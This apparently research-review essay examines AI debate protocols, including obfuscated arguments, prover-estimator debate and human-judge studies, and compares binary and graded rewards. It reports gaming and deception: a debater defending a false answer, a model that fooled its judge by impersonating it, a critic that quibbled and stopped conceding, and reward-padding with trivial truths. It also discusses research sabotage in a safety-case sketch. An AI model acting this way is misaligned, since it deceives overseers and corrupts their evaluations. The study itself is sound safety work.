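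Another concern is that both debaters may be wrong. Judges in the 2019 experiments had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied. This makes judging easier, and it makes honesty the best strategy if judges then prefer honest debaters to dishonest ones more than half the time. But early in training, one AI debater might say "by half" and the other "raised deaths". A judge looking for perfect honesty has no reason to prefer either, so the verdict may be random. Barnes and colleagues worried that a small improvement in honesty would then bring no increase in reward.

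A judge who asks which answer is better would at least choose "by half". A commenter on the report pointed out that the debater who lies more will usually be caught first, which provides some gradient toward honesty. The commenter added that this depends on how strictly judges treat mistakes on irrelevant points. A very strict judge might rule against the more honest debater over a rounding error that the opponent happened to find first.

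### A false total made of nearly true parts

Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which a debater can defend a false answer even though nothing is ambiguous. The debaters must say how many numbers in a very long list have some property. They can count short stretches of the list exactly, but for longer ones they have only a heuristic that gives a rough estimate. They happen to know the correct total for the whole list.

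Suppose the true total is 10,000 and the dishonest debater claims 10,016. It has to support this with a count for each half of the list. The heuristic gives 4,990 and 5,006, which add up to 9,996, 20 short of the claimed total. The debater therefore adds 10 to each estimate and claims 5,000 and 5,016.

If the true counts are 4,993 and 5,007, these claims are too high by 7 and 9. The honest debater knows the total is wrong, but it has only the same rough estimates for the halves, so it can't tell where the error is. It picks a half to challenge, and the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way. On average, each split halves the error in the part under discussion, from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Since counts are whole numbers, further splits leave some parts wrong by 1 and the rest exactly right.

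The judge's finding depends on how many splits it takes to reach a stretch short enough to count. The table shows how often three kinds of judge would catch the error in a randomly chosen part, assuming that the parts have similar true counts and that the dishonest debater spreads the error of 16 across them as evenly as possible.

| Splits | True count per part | Parts that are wrong | Strict judge | Judge who allows an error of 1 | Judge who allows an error of 1% |
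|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | All, by 8 | Always | Always | Never |
| 4 | 625 | All, by 1 | Always | Never | Never |
| 7 | 78 | 1 in 8, by 1 | 12.5% | Never | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 64, by 1 | 1.6% | Never | 1.6% |

A strict judge works well while every part contains some of the error. After ten splits, only 16 of the 1,024 parts are wrong, so even a strict judge will nearly always see a correct count and rule for the dishonest debater. In general, if the total is wrong by k, the honest debater will probably miss the error once the number of splits is well above log₂ k, which is 4 here. The dishonest debater needs a fairly accurate heuristic, since poor estimates would make more parts wrong.

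Allowing an error of 1 in every part is much worse, because with 1,024 parts the total could be wrong by as much as 1,024, or about 10%. A tolerance of 1% is safer for sums, because if every part is within 1% of its true count, the total is too. That would be reasonable if the debater had claimed "about 10,000", but if the question asks for the exact total, it lets 10,016 through. Relative errors also build up when an argument multiplies numbers instead of adding them.

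A strict judge can find an honest debater wrong in the same way. Suppose the honest debater has to defend the correct total of 10,000 by giving a count for each half. Its estimates add up to 9,996, so it adds 2 to each and claims 4,992 and 5,008. Both are wrong by 1. It could honestly say "about 4,992" and "about 5,008", and a tolerant judge would accept this but might also accept the dishonest debater's figures.

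Barnes and Christiano later found that people could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They call an argument obfuscated if it contains a few errors that neither debater can locate. When a judge checks one step of such an argument, the step is almost always correct. Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 statements. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a final statement, one was roughly 100% confident and the other roughly 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Prover-estimator debate, a newer method that attaches probabilities to claims, tries to address obfuscated arguments.

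### Human judges and contested claims

Most recent experiments use simpler debates, in which two AI systems argue for a few rounds and the judge then decides the original question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this format in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19, each labelled true or false. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence level, questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, and then answered again. For comparison, they judged claims with a single AI consultant, which argued for the correct answer about half the time.

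Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant, over 448 sessions of each. The published version adds human judges for claims about climate change, and in it Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat the consultant by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

Some of the difference may be due to the choice of judges. The debate sessions came second, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. But this selection doesn't explain why the judges became more accurate during the debates.

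After a debate, the judges' confidence levels were only slightly more informative than always reporting 50%, and after consultancy they were considerably worse. The judges' average Brier penalty was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%.

The study offers little evidence about approximate claims, because its screening instructions excluded vague claims and broad terms that nobody could clearly verify. Some inexact claims remained, including that droplets from talking can stay in the air for "eight to 14 minutes", that people without symptoms "may carry just as much" virus, and that men "often" have higher levels of antibodies than women. But Rahman and colleagues don't report separate results for such claims, and the judges still had to call each one true or false.

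Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose between two statements about little-known science and technology. For example, one statement might say that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that it supported exploratory research. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single consultant didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

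Carro and colleagues made each debater in this experiment stick to one general line of argument, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had or had not existed. They feared that the debaters, which had been trained to be truthful, would otherwise use ambiguous language to drift towards a shared position. The rule also prevented a debater from saying that the truth lies somewhere in between.

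### A moderator that gives too many neutral verdicts

A judge with more than two possible verdicts doesn't have to name a winner. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which one AI debater supports a claim and another attacks it. An AI moderator can then call the claim supported or refuted, or give one of two neutral verdicts, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

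The system's developers tested it on 500 real claims from fact-checking organizations. The table gives results for a small Llama model, used either alone or as the moderator, with evidence from an automatic search. The last two columns show how often the model gave each neutral verdict to claims whose correct verdict was different.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting evidence" |
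|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Debate made the untrained model more accurate overall but doubled its rate of mistaken neutral verdicts. He et al. suggest that the moderator was trying to avoid contradicting either debater. This supports the objection that a middle label can let whoever assigns it avoid taking a side.

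Training on claims with known verdicts nearly eliminated the problem. But these rates don't show whether the trained moderator still gives a neutral verdict when it should, since a moderator that never gave one would score 0% in both columns. Training also accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. A single model trained on the same kind of task reached 70.2% without any debate.

The test includes a few inexact claims but has no separate results for them. One is that nobody should cut a baby's umbilical cord until an hour after birth. This is directionally correct, because a short delay is beneficial, but the medical guidance in the debate recommends only 30 to 60 seconds. The moderator called the claim refuted, which matches the official label, and acknowledged the benefit of waiting in its written explanation.

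In another debate, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett "was confirmed" as a US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The debater attacking it argued that "confirmed" was ambiguous and could mean the day she took up the post, October 27. The moderator ruled the claim supported because it was about the confirmation itself. No cross-examination was needed because the intended meaning was clear from the claim, whereas "about 30%" leaves unclear how much leeway is intended.

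### When the verdict becomes a reward

In all these experiments with recent models, the judge's decisions did not affect how the debaters behaved. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the verdicts to train the debaters. One Gemini model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a maths problem, Bob criticized the solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged, without seeing the reference answer, whether Alice's final answer was correct.

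The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob received 1 − r. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The rewards show only how consistently the judge was persuaded, not how close Alice's answer is to the truth, because each vote is about whether the answer is exactly right.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
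|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Program compares answers with the reference | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but Kenton and colleagues emphasize that without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising later in training while her accuracy fell. She had learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated it. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is good evidence that a critic can protect a weak judge, at least on problems with definite answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which did not train the debaters, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

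Bob's behavior was less reassuring. Some of his criticisms pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but others picked at the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but they occasionally won one or two, and each vote was worth 0.125. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him little. Bob also had a limit of at most 150 words. Without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length.

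Preliminary versions of the training that allowed draws did no better than training without the critic, Bob, although a draw might seem the natural verdict when Bob's only complaint is a quibble. In another test, Bob learned to recognize wrong answers accurately when trained on the correct labels, but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

None of this tests approximate claims, since a program could mark every final answer right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently where correctness is ambiguous. Bob's quibbles suggest one way debate could go wrong there. If Alice said "about 30%", Bob could truthfully object that the cut was 29%, and he would benefit whenever the objection won him a vote. Alice could protect herself by naming an exact figure, even if she was unsure of it.

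## Debate in which claims receive probabilities

If debaters could state probabilities, an honest debater would not have to defend an exact figure it isn't sure of. But a long argument depends on many probabilities, and small errors in them can add up to a wrong conclusion.

### Small errors in a long argument

In their 2023 model of debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated the human judge as a source of random answers. Asked whether a study has a serious flaw, for example, the judge says yes with some fixed probability. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. A judge who is certain to accept each step will accept the conclusion, but one who accepts each step with a probability of 99.9% will accept all 1,000 only 37% of the time. In an argument of T steps, a shift of about 1/T in the judge's probabilities can therefore change the result.

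To limit this effect, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. The argument is K-Lipschitz if the chance of a final yes changes by less than K × δ when the judge is replaced by another whose chance of saying yes differs by at most δ on any question. K can be about 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 steps, but it is only about 1 for a plan that collects 1,000 judgments and adopts one at random.

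In this debate, one debater, Alice, goes through the whole argument and states at each step how likely a human judge is to say yes. A random draw that neither debater controls decides which answer she continues with. The other debater, Bob, can stop her at any step. If he does, human raters answer the question at that step many times, and Alice wins if her probability is close enough to the share of yes answers.

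Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. When Bob objects, Alice wins if roughly three quarters of the raters find one. She doesn't have to call a debatable study flawed or sound, but each rater still answers yes or no, and she still wins or loses depending on whether the share of yes answers is within a tolerance of her estimate.

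The number of human answers grows with K², not with the length of the argument, so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T. For the chain of 1,000 steps, K² is about a million and the method saves nothing. The constants are also far from practical: even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers and has a tolerance of 0.17 percentage points. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Alice also has to write out the entire argument, which may be very long.

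### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Recursive debate avoids writing everything out, but it is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 and could not prevent. In such an argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither debater can tell which part is false, and the opponent loses because it can't point to the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. If every range is equally likely to contain the factor, Bob has a 10% chance of picking the false claim. Alice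 can then split the range he picked into ten smaller ones.

Bob does better if he can answer with probabilities. He gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice then has to pick one claim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. She scores the size of Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses that amount if she gets it wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as Alice can't find a mistake in his probabilities.

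### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate is a newer method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities to claims.

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability p that the answer is yes. A random draw says yes with probability p, and Alice earns a small starting payment if the draw matches her answer.
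2. Alice says whether p is too high, about right or too low.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims and gives a rule for how they settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
5. A trusted random source draws a yes or no for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities. The rule turns these into an outcome for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
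6. If Alice said "too low", she earns the round's stake times (outcome − p). If she said "too high", she earns the negative of this amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.
7. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round examines it with a larger stake. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the random outcome.

Suppose that 30 studies have tested a drug and 20 of them found fewer deaths. Alice truthfully says that most of the studies found fewer deaths. Bob could check this but gives it a probability of only 60%. If the starting payment is 1, his error lowers Alice's payment by 0.4 on average. She says that 60% is too low and makes each study a subclaim.

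If Bob now rates the studies honestly, the rule always gives a majority, and with a stake of 4, Alice earns 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6. To stay consistent with his 60% instead, Bob has to make the majority fail in 40% of the draws. He can wrongly mark five of the 20 favourable studies in each of those draws, which leaves 15 out of 30. If he varies which five he marks, he gives each of the 20 studies a probability of 90%. Alice earns nothing on average in this round, but she can pick one of these studies for the judge to read. With a stake of 16, she earns 16 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.6. Bob loses the same amount whether he stops lying early or late, because each stake is four times the previous one.

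### What the proofs guarantee

The first of the two main results, called completeness, guarantees an honest Alice a positive expected payoff, however much computing power Bob has. It requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that small errors in Bob's probabilities can't grow too fast between the subclaims and the conclusion. Let ρ be the largest factor by which these errors can grow at each split. If each stake is ρ times the previous one and the largest stake is 1, Alice's expected payoff after d splits is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three splits and ρ = 4, this minimum is 1/256.

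The other result, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy of hers, there is a Bob against whom her average payoff is below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an allowance that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most 60% of the honest amount, plus η. This holds even if her arguments are delicate or obfuscated, so the guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on how fast errors grow.

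The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. Its procedure can't be run, because each step would need the true answers. The bound on Bob's size also at least quadruples with every extra subclaim in a split, so it is useful only for small splits. Bob also needs access to Alice's abilities. In a discussion of the method, Irving said we shouldn't expect the guarantee to hold if Alice is a much stronger model that can hide things from Bob.

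Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026. The earlier definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim regardless of the answers to previous subclaims. It also required the error to shrink toward the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained that if Bob gave each subclaim 90%, he should give the main claim about 95%. The corrected proofs limit only how often Bob is wrong about each subclaim overall, so he can make his mistakes coincide or alternate. Errors may now grow at each split, as long as the stakes grow as fast. This covers more kinds of argument, but the honest payoff falls quickly as ρ rises.

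### Thirty studies and a chain of twenty claims

The factor ρ measures how stable an argument is, with lower values meaning greater stability. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε, however he links his mistakes.

Stability is easy to calculate for simple arguments. The claim that most of the drug studies are favourable fails only if Bob gets at least five of the 20 favourable ones wrong. By spreading these mistakes evenly across the 20, he can make the conclusion fail four times as often as he is wrong about any one study, so the stability is 20/5 = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the stability requirement to a check that scientists make when they combine studies, in which they drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion would not change here, because dropping one favourable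 study leaves 19 favourable studies out of 29.

An argument that needs all 20 of its claims to be true is much more fragile. Suppose Bob gives each claim a 95% chance. If his errors are independent, the probability that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But he could arrange for exactly one claim to be false in every draw, with each claim equally likely to be the false one. Each claim would then be false in 5% of the draws, and the conclusion would always fail. If all 20 claims failed together instead, the conclusion would hold 95% of the time. The 95% figures are compatible with any of these results.

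| Argument, with all the claims it relies on true | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 claims is enough | 20 | 1 |
| More than half of 30 studies must agree, and all do | 15 | 2 |
| All of 3 claims must be true | 1 | 3 |
| More than half of 30 studies must agree, and 20 do | 5 | 4 |
| All of 20 claims must be true | 1 | 20 |

### What delicate arguments cost an honest prover

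Suppose Alice's argument has three layers of splits and each stake is four times the last, rising from a starting payment of 1 to a final stake of 256. Bob falsely gives her true conclusion a probability of 0, so she loses the starting payment of 1 that she would have earned against an honest Bob. If every split has a stability of 4, the smallest error he can end up with on a bottom claim is 1/64, and Alice wins 256/64 = 4 when the judge confirms that claim. If every split is a chain of 20 claims, he can reduce the error to 1/8,000, and she wins 0.03.

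Alice also earns about nothing if she lies, so the payments hardly distinguish lying from honestly making a delicate argument. In effect, the protocol rejects a correct argument because small errors could have overturned it.

The designer could restore the guarantee for the chain by raising the stakes 20-fold each round, but the honest payoff would then fall from 1/256 to 1/160,000 of the largest stake. The allowance η would have to shrink in proportion, and the bound on Bob's computation, which grows with 1/η², would become about 390,000 times larger.

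Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by saying that, for fuzzy questions, arguments that depend on tiny changes in a subclaim's probability are "inherently unreliable". This is convincing when the subclaims are rough estimates. A reader who is 95% sure of each of 20 claims, and doesn't know how their errors are related, should not be confident that all of them are true. It would be sensible to reject an argument that needs all 20, even if its conclusion is right.

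The defence is weaker for proofs. Each step in a computer-checked proof can be practically certain, but stability depends only on the argument's structure, and a proof is still a long chain. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes objected that the 2025 definition excluded proofs and every other argument in which errors can accumulate. She also thought that the protocol did not solve the examples from the 2020 report, where the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated excludes the false ones, but it also excludes honest arguments that look the same.

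The corrected definition answers part of her objection, because short chains can now be stable enough. The calculation that the drug cut deaths by 29% depends on three things being right: the two death rates and the arithmetic. Its stability is 3, which is better than that of the 20 favourable studies out of 30.

Longer proofs remain a problem even if Alice splits them into small pieces. She can divide a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, and each split then has a stability of only 2, but her guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048 of the largest stake. A judge who checked one step at random would find a single false step 1 time in 1,024, so the debate offers no clear advantage. This may not matter much for mathematics, since programs can check formal proofs. It matters more for legal arguments, software reviews and research plans, which can involve many necessary steps and have no such checker.

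Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making arguments more stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. Voting helps if the pieces of evidence are wrong independently of each other, but Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that somebody has to establish this, and a human judge may not be able to.

Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't protect Alice from a Bob who coordinates his mistakes. Suppose each of the 20 necessary claims has nine pieces of evidence. In each draw, Bob picks one claim at random and gets five of its nine pieces wrong. The conclusion always fails, although he is wrong about each piece only 1/20 × 5/9 = 2.8% of the time. This worsens the stability from 20 to 36. Extra evidence reduces random errors, but it also lets a dishonest estimator spread small errors over more pieces.

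### Each subclaim is still true or false

Bob's probabilities, like those of a calibrated verifier, express his uncertainty about whether a claim is true, not how close the claim is to the truth. The random draw turns every subclaim into 1 or 0, and the judge's final verdict is also 1 or 0. A well-informed Bob should therefore give "the drug cut deaths by half" and "the drug raised deaths" the same probability, near 0.

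The probability that a claim of "about 30%" should receive depends on whether the judge accepts approximations. When raters disagree, their answers can produce something like a graded score. Perhaps 90% of raters would accept the claim if the true figure were 29%, 40% would if it were 26%, and none would if it were 15%. The probability would then fall as the claim got further from the truth. But this happens only because raters draw the line in different places, and a clear written rule would remove the effect.

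Alice also has to answer the original question yes or no, because only Bob gives probabilities. An honest prover who thinks the drug probably worked can't say "70%", so she has to answer "yes" or find a narrower claim she is sure of. She can express an approximation as explicit limits, such as "the cut was at least 27%" and "the cut was at most 33%". Both claims are true, a judge can check each one, and an argument that needs both has a stability of only 2.

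Explicit limits also help when a debater uses the same term in different senses in different subclaims, a weakness that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Human judges may miss the inconsistency if they see only the final subclaims, and prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize it. For example, "about 30%" could mean 28% in one subclaim and 30% in another. Cross-examination can expose the difference, and Buhl and colleagues hope that future methods will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

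Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Regularly rejecting honest approximations is a systematic error, and Bob would learn to predict it, as agents trained on a calibration reward do.

### A first attempt at training

The theory assumes that Bob can learn good probabilities and that Alice can learn to find his mistakes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this with small Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long, and stronger AI models acted as the final judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to improve its calibration, and the prover after every fifth batch.

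Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier penalty fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. With the larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

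Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behavior. They say the result doesn't refute the theory, and the experiment was too limited to do so. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the experiment didn't specifically test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to be calibrated, not to minimize the prover's payoff, so they didn't test whether an honest prover can withstand an estimator that lies. The poor subclaims do show a practical problem that comes before stability, since the prover has to split a claim sensibly before anyone can ask how errors combine.

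### If the aim is honesty

Buhl and colleagues consider what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's share of wrong answers low enough that the agent can't do serious harm.

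Buhl and colleagues need stability for this argument but give no evidence of stability, because they don't yet know how to support that claim. In their account, prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question, so instability makes the system less useful but not unsafe. They also suggest that a future method might not need stability if it aimed for honesty but not accuracy.

That would be a substantial change, because their sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. An agent that sincerely misremembers 29% as 50% is dishonest by this definition, though not by the more ordinary one. Suppose two agents consider the same chain of 20 claims and treat the errors as independent. One gives each claim 93% and the conclusion 23%, while the other gives each claim 97% and the conclusion 54%. A small difference in their beliefs about each claim leads to very different answers.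 Both agents may still be honest in the ordinary sense, because instability makes it hard to get the right number but doesn't prevent an agent from sincerely reporting its own.

A judge can check a claim about a drug more easily than a claim about what an agent believes. Prover-estimator debate rewards agents based on whether subclaims are true, so it can't distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie. A method aimed at honesty would need evidence about the agent's beliefs, such as whether separate copies give consistent answers, though the copies might all repeat the same lie.

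The choice also affects how the safety case treats approximations. In the sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker takes part in several debates on each finished research paper, with questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" The company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If the judge is strict, a single "30%" in place of 29% could get the paper rejected. Buhl and colleagues also assume that each of the system's errors has the worst possible consequences, since they can't tell in advance which ones will be harmful. This is a reasonable precaution against sabotage, but it means if the judge counts rounding as an error, a harmless rounded figure uses up as much of the permitted error rate as a faked result.

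## Binary, graded and calibrated rewards compared in training

Whether a judge accepts a rounded figure also matters in ordinary training, where each verdict changes the model. The scoring formulas predict what an agent would do if it always maximized its reward. Real models move only part of the way towards that behavior, and they learn only from the answers they try. A rule that seems harsh judging by the formulas can therefore work well in practice.

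### All or nothing for a long answer

The best evidence for binary rewards comes from an experiment on factual writing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They saved up to ten web pages for each request. A larger Qwen model compared each answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so one wrong date in a long answer was enough for a 0. The training also penalized the trained models for drifting too far from their original behavior.

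For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models on a VeriScore reward, the share of an answer's claims that the saved pages support. The table gives results for the larger model.

| Measure | Before training | Binary reward | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Incorrect claims about other, often obscure subjects | 47.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
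| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Chat quality, as scored by an AI judge | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

In long answers, the binary reward was somewhat better for biographies and about equal for other subjects. Its advantage was clearer in chat quality, which fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the graded one, even though Chen and colleagues ran the graded training for only half as many steps to limit the damage.

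The binary reward also made the model more selective, mostly by removing claims it would have got wrong. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The binary reward's good result also depended on a penalty that held the model near its original behavior. If a claim has a probability p of being right, adding it to an answer multiplies the answer's chance of passing by p. The agent therefore never gains reward by adding a claim it is unsure of, and the safest policy is to say almost nothing. An answer with 14 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, passes 49% of the time, and one with 30 such claims passes 21% of the time. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

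The same is true for short questions, where "I don't know" earns 1, whereas Kalai and colleagues assumed it earns 0 in their argument about guessing. Abstaining always earns at least as much as answering, so an agent that only maximized reward would never answer. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, and its accuracy on the rest was 40.2%, up from 22.3%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it did as well as the original model, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

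### How the model collected partial credit

If an answer makes four claims and one is false, its VeriScore reward is 0.75. Adding six obvious truths raises the reward to 0.9, though the answer is no more useful and still contains the mistake. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes the false claim.

The model that Chen and colleagues trained on VeriScore learned to add true but irrelevant information and to replace details with trivially true general statements. Amatya and colleagues saw the same behavior when a model explained what garden designers do.

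Chen and colleagues found that chat quality suffered even when they made the reward binary by giving 1 to any answer whose VeriScore passed 0.5. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. Using the same verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10 failed because the model learned which styles the verifier preferred. They attribute their success to judging the whole response at once and giving no partial credit.

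None of these alternatives measured how close a false claim was to the truth. The 0-to-10 rating mainly measured the verifier's confidence that the response contained an error. Its instructions suggested 3 or 4 for one clear contradiction and 0 to 2 for several, so it mixed confidence with the number of mistakes. It had no rule for giving "the drug cut deaths by half" more credit than "the drug raised deaths". The experiment is therefore good evidence against counting supported claims, but it doesn't test scoring claims by how close they are to the truth.

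The binary verifier also received eight passages for a whole response, while VeriScore received four shorter ones for each claim. This difference in evidence may explain some of the difference in results.

### Rounded figures and hedges under this verifier

The binary verifier's instructions list wrong dates, statistics, quantities and percentages as errors. They allow paraphrases, reasonable inferences and "minor formatting differences", but don't mention rounding or set a tolerance. If a web page gives the drug's effect as 29% and the answer says "about 30%", the verifier could treat this as a paraphrase or as a wrong percentage. If it marks the percentage wrong, the whole answer gets a reward of 0, however many of its other claims are correct.

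The instructions are much more lenient about vagueness. Omitting information is not an error, and a statement passes if the documents neither support nor contradict it. "The drug cut deaths" and "the drug may have cut deaths" should both pass, while "the drug cut deaths by half" should fail. An agent that has learned only the direction of the effect can therefore get the full reward by reporting it, and an agent that can also recall the figure of 29% gets no extra reward for including it.

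Hedging probably doesn't explain the fall in incorrect claims. Chen and colleagues' scoring tool for long answers extracts the factual association even when it is hedged with a phrase such as "may be", so a false claim with "may" in it would usually still count as false. The model could have become vaguer, though. "Born in the 1950s" and an exact date of birth each count as one correct claim, so the totals can't show whether the remaining claims became less detailed. In their published examples, the binary-trained model gives more detail than the VeriScore-trained one.

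### The argument from physics problems

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, gives a more theoretical argument for 0/1 rewards and reports an experiment on olympiad problems. The binary reward is 1 if a number is within 1% of the reference answer, or if a formula or multiple-choice option matches, and 0 otherwise. The alternative adds 0.10 for putting the final answer in the required format, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction. It subtracts 0.25 for some violations of conservation laws, and the total is capped at 1.

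The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, as GRPO does. Yang argues that partial credit therefore matters only when it changes the order of the answers. However, changes in the gaps between rewards matter too. In Yang's data, partial credit reordered 14.3% of the pairs of answers, and 87% of those reorderings were among wrong answers. Partial credit thus mostly changed which wrong answers were favored, based on their form.

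Yang illustrates this with eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 19.6. Applying the GRPO formula to the rewards gives the advantages in the last two columns, which differ slightly from the values Yang reports.

| Answer | Binary reward | Partial-credit reward | Binary advantage | Partial-credit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four answers) | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
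| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.59 |

The answer 19.8 is off by 1.02%, so it just misses the tolerance. Partial credit still pushes the model away from 19.8 about twice as strongly as from 42.0, which is neatly written but more than double the true value.

Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 60 steps with each reward. The binary version scored 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points higher than the partial-credit version on three tests with open-ended answers, and about the same on a fourth. On the olympiad problems that Yang held back for testing, the binary version scored 25.6% and the partial-credit version 19.2%. Yang ran the partial-credit version only once, but the standard deviation across three binary runs was 1.7 points, so the 6.4-point difference is unlikely to be luck.

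This is a good argument against rewarding form, but not against rewarding closeness to the correct answer. If partial credit were 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0, 19.8 would earn 0.99 and 42.0 would earn 0. Yang also removed problems that the model always or never solved. Partial credit should help most on the problems it never solves, because a binary reward gives no training signal there.

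### What a calibration reward achieved

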